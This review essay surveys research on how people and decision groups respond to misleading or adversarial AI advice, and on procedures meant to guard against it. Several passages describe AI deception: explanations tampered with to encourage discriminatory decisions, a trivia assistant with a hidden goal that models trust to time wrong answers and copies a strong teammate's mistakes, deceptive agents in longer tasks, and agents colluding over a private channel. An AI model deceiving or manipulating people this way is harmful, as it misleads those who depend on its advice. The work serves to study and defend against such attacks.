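*When AI Persuades* (Fan, Zhang and Yuan, 2026) studied how people respond when an AI argues well for a wrong answer. The 205 participants came from a US university and an online platform. Each saw 40 exam-style questions with an AI's answer and a short explanation, and rated their trust from 1 to 7. The AI gave the right answer with a sound explanation on 10 questions and a wrong answer with a misleading explanation on the other 30.

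In about 65% of cases, participants said they based their trust mainly on the explanation. Average trust in those cases was 4.53 for misleading explanations and 4.59 for sound ones, which is not a significant difference.

This near-equality leaves out the cases in which people were best able to spot an error. When participants said they had relied on their own knowledge, their trust averaged 5.76 for right answers and 4.47 for wrong ones. With these cases and those in which participants relied on the explanation combined, trust averaged about 4.9 for sound explanations and 4.5 for misleading ones, so participants could tell the two apart somewhat, but not well.

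The subject of the question also mattered a great deal, as the average ratings show.

| Subject | Sound explanation, right answer | Misleading explanation, wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Biology, medicine and health | 4.76 | 5.10 |
| Business and management | 4.56 | 5.07 |
| Mathematics and logic | 4.98 | 3.95 |
| Politics and history | 4.92 | 3.82 |
| Social sciences and law | 5.04 | 3.92 |

In the two subjects closest to hospital and bank work, people trusted the wrong answers more than the right ones. Fan and colleagues suggest that readers in these fields expect an authoritative tone and statistics, which a misleading explanation can easily include. Average trust in misleading explanations was also higher on hard questions (4.72) than on easy ones (3.69).

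The sound explanations may also have been written more plainly than the misleading ones. The paper defines them in one place as having no persuasive framing, but elsewhere describes a single template for both kinds. If the misleading explanations were more polished, the table partly compares polished writing with plain writing. The researchers also discarded the explanations that a language model had rated least trustworthy, so participants saw relatively convincing ones.

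Participants judged alone, and their ratings measure trust rather than reliance. The questions were also outside their own professions. A cardiologist at the tumour board would judge a claim about the heart from her own knowledge, while the surgeon might judge it by how well the explanation reads. The board could then be safer than most of its members, if the cardiologist attends and speaks up.

An explanation can change decisions even when the recommendation stays the same. In *Utilizing Human Behavior Modeling to Manipulate Explanations in AI-Assisted Decision Making*, Li and Yin (2024) asked people to predict incomes or reoffending, or to judge whether texts were biased or toxic. Everyone on a given task saw the same AI predictions, with a display of how much each feature had contributed. For some participants, the researchers altered the display to encourage discriminatory decisions,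 such as predicting that Black defendants would reoffend and white defendants would not.

The altered explanations made people's decisions significantly less fair, and people generally noticed nothing odd about the explanations. A bank that checked only its AI's risk scores would miss this kind of tampering, because the scores would be unchanged.

People also rarely detect deception when they work with an AI over a longer task. In *Are You Sure?*, 303 participants used deceptive AI agents in nine scenarios, including one in healthcare. Only 8.6% noticed the deception, and in some scenarios specialists were more susceptible than other people.

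### An adversarial assistant in a team

The trivia experiment by Musaffar and colleagues comes closest to testing a compromised display, because whole teams worked with an AI whose hidden objective was to make them fail. On each of the 25 questions, the three students first answered privately, then saw the AI's answer and divided influence points among themselves and the AI. The team's score was the number of points it had given to whoever was right. After each question, the students learned the correct answer.

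On the first ten questions, the assistant behaved normally and was right 75% of the time. On the last fifteen, it used a model of how the students' trust was changing to decide whether a right or a wrong answer would do more damage. A wrong answer hurt the team immediately but also reduced the students' trust in the assistant, which limited the damage it could do later.

When the assistant gave a wrong answer, it chose one that a student with a good record had already given. The other students then saw a strong teammate and the AI agree, although the AI had copied the teammate. This is double counting, but with the AI repeating a person's mistake rather than the usual reverse.

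Musaffar and colleagues tested two versions of the attack. One predicted trust with a neural network trained on data from earlier teams, and it significantly lowered the scores of its 13 teams (p < 0.01). The other used a simpler psychological model, and the scores of its 12 teams did not fall significantly (p = 0.12). A summary of the 2026 conference version of their paper, on the website Paper Notes, gives the falls as 24% and 15%, respectively.

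These percentages compare the last fifteen questions with the first ten, when the team had a helpful assistant. Some of the fall could therefore come from losing good advice rather than following bad advice. Suppose each student is right 40% of the time and the team always divides its points equally among the three students and the AI.

| Assistant | Share of points on right answers | Change |
|---|---|---|
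| Right 75% of the time | 49% | – |
| Absent | 40% | −18% |
| Always wrong | 30% | −38% |

On these assumptions, a team that ignored its assistant after the tenth question would lose 18% of its score, more than the 15% fall under the weaker attack. Scores fell 24% under the stronger attack, which would mean it left teams somewhat worse off than having no AI. The experiment can't show whether this is true, because it had no teams without an assistant and none whose assistant was helpful throughout. Teams did not choose much harder questions during the attack. Hard questions made up 49% of their choices, compared with 47% before it.

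Under the stronger attack, the students gave steadily fewer points to the AI's answers, but Musaffar and colleagues conclude that this distrust came too late to prevent significant harm. The students also did not learn to give more weight to their best teammate.

Feedback is slower in medicine and lending than in trivia, which could make an attack either stronger or weaker. The students learned the right answer within minutes, while a tumour board may wait years to find out whether a treatment worked, so the board would have less reason to become suspicious. But the attacking program also needed a record of who had been right on each question, and it would have had little to go on at a hospital. Musaffar and colleagues consider their attack largely ineffective in real-world conditions for reasons of this kind. In a follow-up, *Detection of Adversarial Intent in Human-AI Teams Using LLMs*,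 Musaffar, Singh and Bullo (2026) report that the best language models classified ten-round stretches of play as helpful or adversarial with about 82% accuracy.

Voting does not correct an error that the whole team has seen on the screen. In *Human-AI Teaming Under Deception* (2025), people made two-way choices in a virtual-reality drone task under a high workload, with an AI that was consistently wrong. Simulated teams of eight that decided by majority vote were right only 42.6% of the time, below the 50% expected by chance. The benchmark for the best individual was 82.6%, so some people resisted the AI, but their votes counted no more than anyone else's. If members erred independently and ties were settled at random, an average individual accuracy of about 47% would produce the 42.6% result.

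### Endorsements and decision records

An example chat log from Musaffar and colleagues shows how an AI's answer can gain human support. On the fourth question, before the attack began, two students had privately chosen Berkshire, while the third student and the AI had chosen Hertfordshire. One of the students who had chosen Berkshire then guessed Hertfordshire "only because AI" had given that answer, and the other soon leaned the same way.

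This student explained the change of mind, so the teammates could tell that it added no evidence. If a surgeon remarks that the patient's heart is fine without saying that he read it on the screen, his colleagues may count his remark as a second finding. In a committee that settles on a number, members may keep averaging towards a false figure, as in DeGroot's model. The savings-bank experiment suggests that the surgeon's name alone could make colleagues more likely to accept the claim, since customers followed the same AI-assisted advice more often when they knew a banker had been involved.

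No experiment appears to have followed a false item from a group's decision into its records and on to later decisions. The studies of copied notes make this plausible, as does the finding that language models accept false claims more readily in discharge notes. A tumour board's minutes use the same confident clinical language. If the minutes wrongly list normal heart function, the AI's next summary could cite the board as its source, and readers would not know that the board had taken the claim from an earlier AI summary.

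Repetition would be especially harmful if it discouraged people from checking. Suppose there is a 20% chance at each meeting that someone opens the original heart scan and corrects the record. The chance that the error remains after three meetings is then 0.8³, or 51%. If each new entry in the minutes halves the chance of a check, from 20% to 10% and then 5%, the chance that the error remains rises to 68%.

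### False market news

On 23 April 2013, hackers took over the Associated Press's Twitter account and posted that two explosions at the White House had injured President Obama. The Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of large American companies, fell by about 1% within minutes. It recovered almost as quickly once the news agency and the White House denied the report.

Traders had good reason to trust the channel, and they all saw the same message at about the same time. Anyone who doubted it could also see prices falling, which looked like evidence that other people had confirmed the news. Many sellers knew only what the tweet said, so the fall in prices had the same effect as the surgeon's remark. Commentators also blamed trading programs that scan the news for keywords, though it is hard to say how much of the selling came from them.

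Unlike a trader, a credit committee doesn't have to act within seconds. But the false tweet was unusually easy to disprove, because reporters were already inside the White House. A false sales figure for a small company might go uncorrected until the company missed a loan payment. The episode is good evidence that one false item in a trusted channel can prompt many professionals to act at once, but weaker evidence about a group that meets to discuss what it has read.

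### Attacks on trust in a useful AI

An attacker might instead want people to ignore an AI that works well. In *Strategic Adversarial Attacks in AI-assisted Decision Making to Reduce Human Trust and Reliance* (2023), Lu, Li and colleagues asked 225 crowd workers to identify the birds in 26 photographs. For each photograph, participants answered alone, saw the AI's answer, and then made a final choice. The researchers altered five of the first 16 images so that the AI misidentified the bird. For some participants they altered images that people usually felt sure about, and for others they chose the images at random.

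The AI was right on all of the last ten photographs, so anyone who rejected its advice on them was under-relying on it. Participants who had seen it fail on easy images matched its answers less often than those who had seen it fail on random ones (p = 0.031). They also reported somewhat less trust in it, but that difference was not quite significant (p = 0.07).

The effect was small, accounting for about 2% of the variation between participants. A stricter measure of reliance, how often people switched to the AI's answer after first disagreeing with it, did not differ significantly. The experiment suggests that the timing of attacks matters, but it could not measure how much they reduced trust overall because every participant saw some. Lu, Li and colleagues also designed a program to choose the best moments to attack, but they tested it only on simulated decision-makers.

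The participants worked alone. The damage could be larger in a team, because every member sees the failure at once if an AI misreads an obvious scan on a shared display. Those who missed the meeting may hear about it from colleagues, as the doctors in Singapore heard stories of the AI's successes. It would be reasonable for them all to trust the AI less, because an attack on an easy case looks just like an ordinary failure.

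If a false item led a board to stop using the AI, the resulting errors could do more harm than the item itself. Suppose a board is right on 80% of cases without the AI and 85% with it. If one tampered case led the board to ignore the AI for the next 200 patients, it would make about ten more wrong decisions.

### Compromised displays in real teams

Nobody appears to have published a test in which a real clinical or financial team used a compromised display, even in a simulation. Musaffar and colleagues tested whole teams, but their participants were students answering trivia questions. Simulations with AI agents are a weak substitute. In Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues' *COLOSSEUM* (2026), language-model agents with a private channel sometimes coordinated against their group's shared goal. One of the tasks the researchers built involves transferring hospital patients. However, the agents don't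 have to fear a supervisor or answer to a patient, so their behaviour is poor evidence of whether a nurse would question a surgeon.

Combining results from separate steps does not give a reliable estimate either. If an AI repeats a false detail half the time, and a group follows wrong advice 68% of the time, as in the COMPAS experiment, multiplying the rates gives a wrong decision in 34% of cases. This assumes the two steps are independent, but a false detail that an AI repeats is probably more plausible than one it does not, so people would be more likely to accept it. On the other hand, specialists who have met the patient could recognise errors that crowd workers would miss.

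Researchers could simulate tumour boards with invented patients, showing some boards a correct AI summary and others a summary with one false detail. Each specialist would write down a private opinion before the discussion, and the researchers would record who opened the original scan, who endorsed the summary, and whether the false detail reached the minutes. New specialists would then meet about the same patient with only those minutes and a fresh AI summary, so the researchers could see whether the error survived.

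## Tests of procedures that change how groups use AI

A team can try to guard against wrong AI advice by changing when members see the advice, having someone argue against it, or changing what appears on the screen. Any of these could make the team follow the AI less often. Decisions improve only if most of the extra advice the team rejects is wrong, but an accurate AI gives far more right advice than wrong.

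### Judging before seeing the advice

A credit committee could ask each member to write down a decision before the dashboard shows the risk score or anyone's vote. The score then cannot influence members' first opinions, and those opinions are separate evidence about the borrower. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested a similar rule on individuals in *To Trust or to Think*. They compared ordinary AI advice with three designs meant to make people think for themselves, one of which required a decision before showing the advice. As a group, the three designs reduced over-reliance, but participants gave the lowest ratings to the designs that reduced it most.

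People may still rely heavily on AI after recording their own judgement. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), participants in a pathology task made their own estimates and then moved about halfway to the AI's, with a mean weight of advice of 0.51. They did this whether the move made their estimate better or worse. The dermatologists who judged skin lesions also answered first, but moved only about a tenth of the way.

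There is less evidence from groups. The puzzle groups that agreed on an answer before getting the AI's advice resisted that advice more, whether it was right or wrong.

### Using a second person to break ties

Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, object to the usual practice of showing AI advice to the person who makes the final decision. That person has to tell right advice from wrong, which people do poorly. Berger and colleagues propose a procedure they call the hybrid confirmation tree:

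1. One person judges the case without seeing the AI's answer, and the AI judges it separately.
2. If they agree, their answer is final.
3. If they disagree, a second person judges the case, also without AI advice, and that answer is final.

With two options, consulting a second person only when the first disagrees with the AI gives the same result as a majority vote among both people and the AI.

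Suppose a bank has 1,000 loan applications. Each loan officer is right on 70% of them, the AI is right on 80%, and their errors are independent. The first officer and the AI agree on 620 loans, so a second officer judges the other 380. The table compares this procedure with one in which the first officer sees the AI's advice and decides alone. The column for the second procedure uses average rates from the data Berger and colleagues analysed. When advice contradicted people's own answers, they adopted it 34% of the time if it was correct and rejected it 80% of the time if it was wrong.

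| First officer | AI | Loans | Right with a tie-breaker | Right with AI advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 560 | 560 | 560 |
| Right | Wrong | 140 | 98 | 112 |
| Wrong | Right | 240 | 168 | 82 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 60 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | | 1,000 | 826 | 754 |

The tie-breaker column assumes that the loans the AI misjudges are no harder for people to judge than other loans. In the real data, the second person sided with the AI in 71% of the disagreements where it was right, but overruled it in only 47% of those where it was wrong. At those rates, the bank would get about 796 loans right, which is still better than 754 but fewer than the 800 it would get right by always following the AI.

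Berger and colleagues tested the procedure by recombining answers from earlier experiments. Their ten datasets contained more than 41,000 decisions, including dermatologists' judgements of skin lesions and crowd workers' predictions of rearrest. In all ten datasets, the procedure was more accurate than giving one person AI advice, by 0.2 to 6.6 percentage points and by about 4.5 points on average.

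The gain came from following the AI more often. The procedure was about 10 points more accurate than giving one person the AI's advice when the AI was right, and about 12 points less accurate when it was wrong. Because each case had two options, under-reliance fell and over-reliance rose by these same amounts. Overall accuracy improved because the AI was right on 77% of cases. If the same differences held for a weaker AI, the benefit would disappear once the AI's accuracy fell to about 53%. The procedure would therefore be a poor defence against an AI that someone had tampered with.

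Explaining the AI's advice did not usually close the gap. In 16 comparisons with explained advice, Berger and colleagues found that the procedure was more accurate in 11 and less accurate in three. All three came from a task of spotting fake hotel reviews. People working without AI were right on only 51% of those reviews, so the tie-breaker was little better than chance.

The choice of the second person, who breaks ties, also mattered in tasks people could do. Berger and colleagues divided participants in five datasets into thirds by accuracy. When the second person came from the top third, the procedure beat AI advice by 17 points if the first person came from the bottom third and by about 6 points if the first person also came from the top third. When the second person came from the bottom third, the procedure did 1 to 3 points worse than AI advice. A hospital could therefore have trainees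 judge first and keep its most accurate specialists for disagreements.

The procedure's main drawback is that it takes a second person's time. That person had to break a tie in 22% to 49% of cases, depending on the dataset. The comparison also somewhat favours the procedure, because it sometimes uses two people, while the AI advice goes to only one. But the procedure would save work at a bank with three-member committees, where officers in the example would make 1,380 judgements instead of 3,000.

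That saving comes from dropping the discussion, so a loan officer who had visited the borrower could not tell colleagues what he saw. The people in the datasets also did not know that anyone would use their answers to break a tie. A real tie-breaker who learned that the AI's answer differed from a senior colleague's might side with the colleague. Radiologists arbitrating mammograms have overruled an AI on some cancers it had correctly flagged.

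### An AI devil's advocate

A devil's advocate argues against whatever the group favours so that members do not agree too soon. People often play the role unconvincingly and may worry about annoying their colleagues. In *Enhancing AI-Assisted Group Decision Making through LLM-Powered Devil’s Advocate*, Chiang, Lu and colleagues (2024) gave the role to GPT-3.5, a large language model (LLM) that is now several generations old.

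The task was again to predict whether defendants would reoffend. This time the researchers built the risk model themselves and deliberately excluded Black defendants with fewer than ten earlier offences from its training data. In the experiment, the model's predictions were correct for 37.5% of such defendants and 62.5% of the others. The 350 participants formed 120 groups of two or three. Everyone made a private prediction, saw the model's prediction, discussed the case and then voted. The majority's choice became the group's decision.

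The devil's advocate opposed either the AI's prediction or the group's initial majority. In some groups, it asked three critical questions at the start. In others, it read each message and challenged the writer's reasoning if they were arguing for the position the advocate had to oppose.

| Advocate | Position it opposed | Groups | Result compared with 24 groups without an advocate |
|---|---|---|---|
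| Questions at the start | AI's prediction | 28 | Followed more correct advice, but not quite significantly (p = 0.062) |
| Interactive | AI's prediction | 28 | More accurate (p = 0.047) |
| Questions at the start | Majority | 23 | No significant change |
| Interactive | Majority | 17 | No significant change |

The improvement in accuracy was 0.135 standard deviations, which is at most about 7 percentage points, or half a case out of the eight each group judged. The evidence for it is weak because Chiang and colleagues compared four advocates with no advocate on three measures, and one result just below p = 0.05 among that many comparisons could easily be due to chance.

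It is also unclear whether groups became better at judging when to follow the model. No advocate significantly reduced over-reliance, and the groups whose accuracy rose did not significantly change how often they followed either right or wrong advice. Most of their improvement came on the kinds of defendants in the model's training data. The improvement was not reliable on the Black defendants it had not been trained on, where groups most needed a warning. One advocate asked whether the model was biased against Black defendants, but it could give no evidence because the researchers had not told it how they had trained the model.

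If an advocate always opposes the AI, it objects as often when the AI is right as when it is wrong. Its objections are therefore not evidence of whether the AI is right, unlike those of a colleague who judged the case independently, and only its arguments can help the group. If groups responded by following the AI's advice 10 percentage points less often, whether the advice was right or wrong, they would lose about 1 percentage point of accuracy in this experiment, where the AI was right on 56% of cases, and more with a more accurate AI.

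The interactive advocate that opposed the AI also had drawbacks. Groups with this advocate wrote about 200 more words than groups without an advocate. Their members rated their own performance lower than participants in any other condition did. They also found their teammates' information less useful than members of groups without an advocate did (3.8 against 4.4 on a five-point scale). Some advocates repeated themselves or asked about facts that were not in the profile, and participants began to ignore or mock them.

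One remedy is for an AI assistant to object only when a group seems to be agreeing too quickly. Córdova, Chiang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making*, built such an assistant on GPT-5. After each message, the model scored from 0 to 100 how useful it would be to summarise the discussion, encourage a quiet member or argue for another option. It stepped in only if the highest score was above 70.

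In their experiment, 138 groups of three chose the best of three candidates for a university post. Members had to combine their private facts to identify the best candidate, much like the students who chose a pilot. Some groups had an AI assistant, which did not have the candidates' ratings and did not recommend anyone. All three members chose the best candidate in 56.5% of the groups with an assistant and 32.6% of those without one. The result was the same whether the assistant wrote to the whole group or to each member privately, though participants preferred the shared version.

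This gain is much larger than the earlier advocates produced, but it is unclear how much of it came from the objections, because every assistant could also summarise and encourage. The measure counted a group as wrong if two members chose the best candidate and the third did not. Groups with an assistant voted unanimously far more often, so part of the gain may reflect more agreement rather than better judgement. The experiment also did not measure reliance, because there was no AI recommendation to accept or reject. A tumour board could still use such an assistant to draw out what its quieter members know before the AI's recommendation appears.

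### Speaking for junior members

In *Amplifying Minority Voices*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025) proposed a chatbot that rewords a junior member's private message and posts it to the group as its own view. Unlike a devil's advocate, the chatbot can pass on a fact that only a silent nurse knows. It also posts objections that it generates itself, so senior members cannot tell whether any objection came from a colleague. The design is meant to reduce normative influence, since nobody can punish the junior member for disagreeing.

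Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making*, had 96 people in South Korea make group decisions with and without a chatbot that raises objections. Each of the 24 groups had three "seniors" and one "junior", who believed the seniors would decide whether to give them a bonus. Each group chose someone to promote and a contractor to hire, making one decision without AI and the other with the chatbot. The instructions led seniors to prefer a safe option and juniors a bolder one. In half the groups, the chatbot posted only its own objections, and in the other half it also relayed the junior's.

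The relay made juniors feel worse. With it, they rated how safe they felt to disagree at 3.17 out of 7, compared with 4.25 without AI. Their satisfaction with the decision averaged 3.25, compared with 5.08 in the groups where the chatbot posted only its own objections. Only 12 juniors used the relay, but the interviews suggest why they felt worse. One senior said, "It's an AI, so I just kind of ignored it," and juniors had to watch the others dismiss their ideas. The chatbot also posted only once every eight messages, so an objection could arrive after the discussion had moved on.

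Juniors were happier when the chatbot made its own arguments, and one said they no longer felt like the only person who disagreed. That effect may fade. *Conversational Agents as Catalysts for Critical Thinking* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) apparently describes the same 12 groups, and quotes one senior as saying that as the discussion went on, "I kind of tended to ignore it".

Final decisions matched the seniors' preferences about 80% of the time across the experiment. Neither option was correct and the chatbot was not an expert adviser, so this does not show whether the groups decided well or relied on AI appropriately. But it suggests a problem for hospitals if messages are shared without their human source. If a nurse knows that a patient cannot travel for treatment, the board should take her seriously because she has spoken to the patient, but it cannot take that into account if it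 does not know the message came from her.

### Changing what the screen shows

A shared interface could instead show where each claim came from. For example, it could show "normal heart function" with the date of the scan, the name of the doctor who read it and a link to the original. This would target copied mistakes such as the false note about the woman's heart. Neither the experiments with devil's advocates nor the comparison by Berger and colleagues tested such links.

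The value of source links would depend on whether anyone opened them. If there is a 20% chance at each meeting that someone checks the scan, a mistake has a 51% chance of going unnoticed through three meetings. If links doubled the chance of a check to 40%, that figure would fall to 22%. But a precise-looking source could also reassure people so that they check less often. If it halved the chance of a check to 10%, the mistake would go unnoticed 73% of the time.

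The screen could also mark which members formed their opinions before seeing the AI's advice. If those members agree with the AI, their agreement is stronger evidence than agreement from colleagues who may have copied it. Members would have to use the marks correctly, though, and people given accuracy figures for several advisers used those figures poorly. The marks could also be wrong, because a member might have already seen the AI's advice elsewhere.

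Hiding votes until everyone has answered has better experimental support, although the experiments did not involve AI. Lev Muchnik, Sinan Aral and Sean Taylor (2013) gave randomly chosen comments on a news site a single false upvote, which raised their final ratings by about 25% on average. Mojzisch and Schulz-Hardt (2010) studied group decisions directly in *Knowing others' preferences degrades the quality of group decisions*. People who learned their colleagues' preferences at the start paid less attention to the facts that came up afterwards and made worse choices.

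For a credit committee, this suggests sharing facts about the borrower first, then voting privately and revealing all the votes at once. The committee would also have to hide the risk score until the votes are revealed, or members could copy it. Members would lose some useful information, such as the early doubts of a colleague who knows the industry well. If they then discuss the votes and vote again, pressure from the majority can return.

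### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

Berger and colleagues cite the European Union's AI Act as one reason to keep people involved in important decisions. Article 14 of the Act requires providers to build "high-risk" systems so that the people overseeing them can understand each system's limits, disregard or reverse its output, and remain aware of automation bias.

These requirements cover what each overseer can understand and do, but not who should see the AI's advice first, whether members should vote privately, or how a group should settle disagreements. A hospital could train every doctor to recognise automation bias and still show the AI's recommendation to the whole tumour board before anyone had formed an opinion. Knowing about the bias may also do little to prevent it, since a doctor cannot easily tell whether she agrees with the AI because of the evidence or because she saw its answer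 first.

When a remote biometric system identifies someone, for example from a camera image, one paragraph of the article does require at least two competent people to verify and confirm the match separately before the organisation using the system acts on it. EU or national lawmakers can waive this for policing, migration, border control and asylum where they consider it disproportionate.

The benefit depends on whether "separately" means independently. Suppose each of two officers would wrongly confirm 30% of false matches. If they judge independently, both confirm only 9%. If the second officer sees the first one's answer and always follows it, both confirm 30%. The article does not expressly require the second officer to work without seeing the first answer, and both officers start from the same match proposed by the AI. Requiring both to confirm also means missing more true matches.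 If each independently recognises 90% of true matches, both confirm only 81%.

Article 14 does not yet apply. It was due to take effect for most high-risk systems on 2 August 2026, but an amending law postponed it. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists as high-risk, including remote biometric identification and credit scoring of individuals, and 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU laws already regulate, such as medical devices. Because the listed credit use covers the creditworthiness of people, a risk score for a company's loan may fall outside Article 14.
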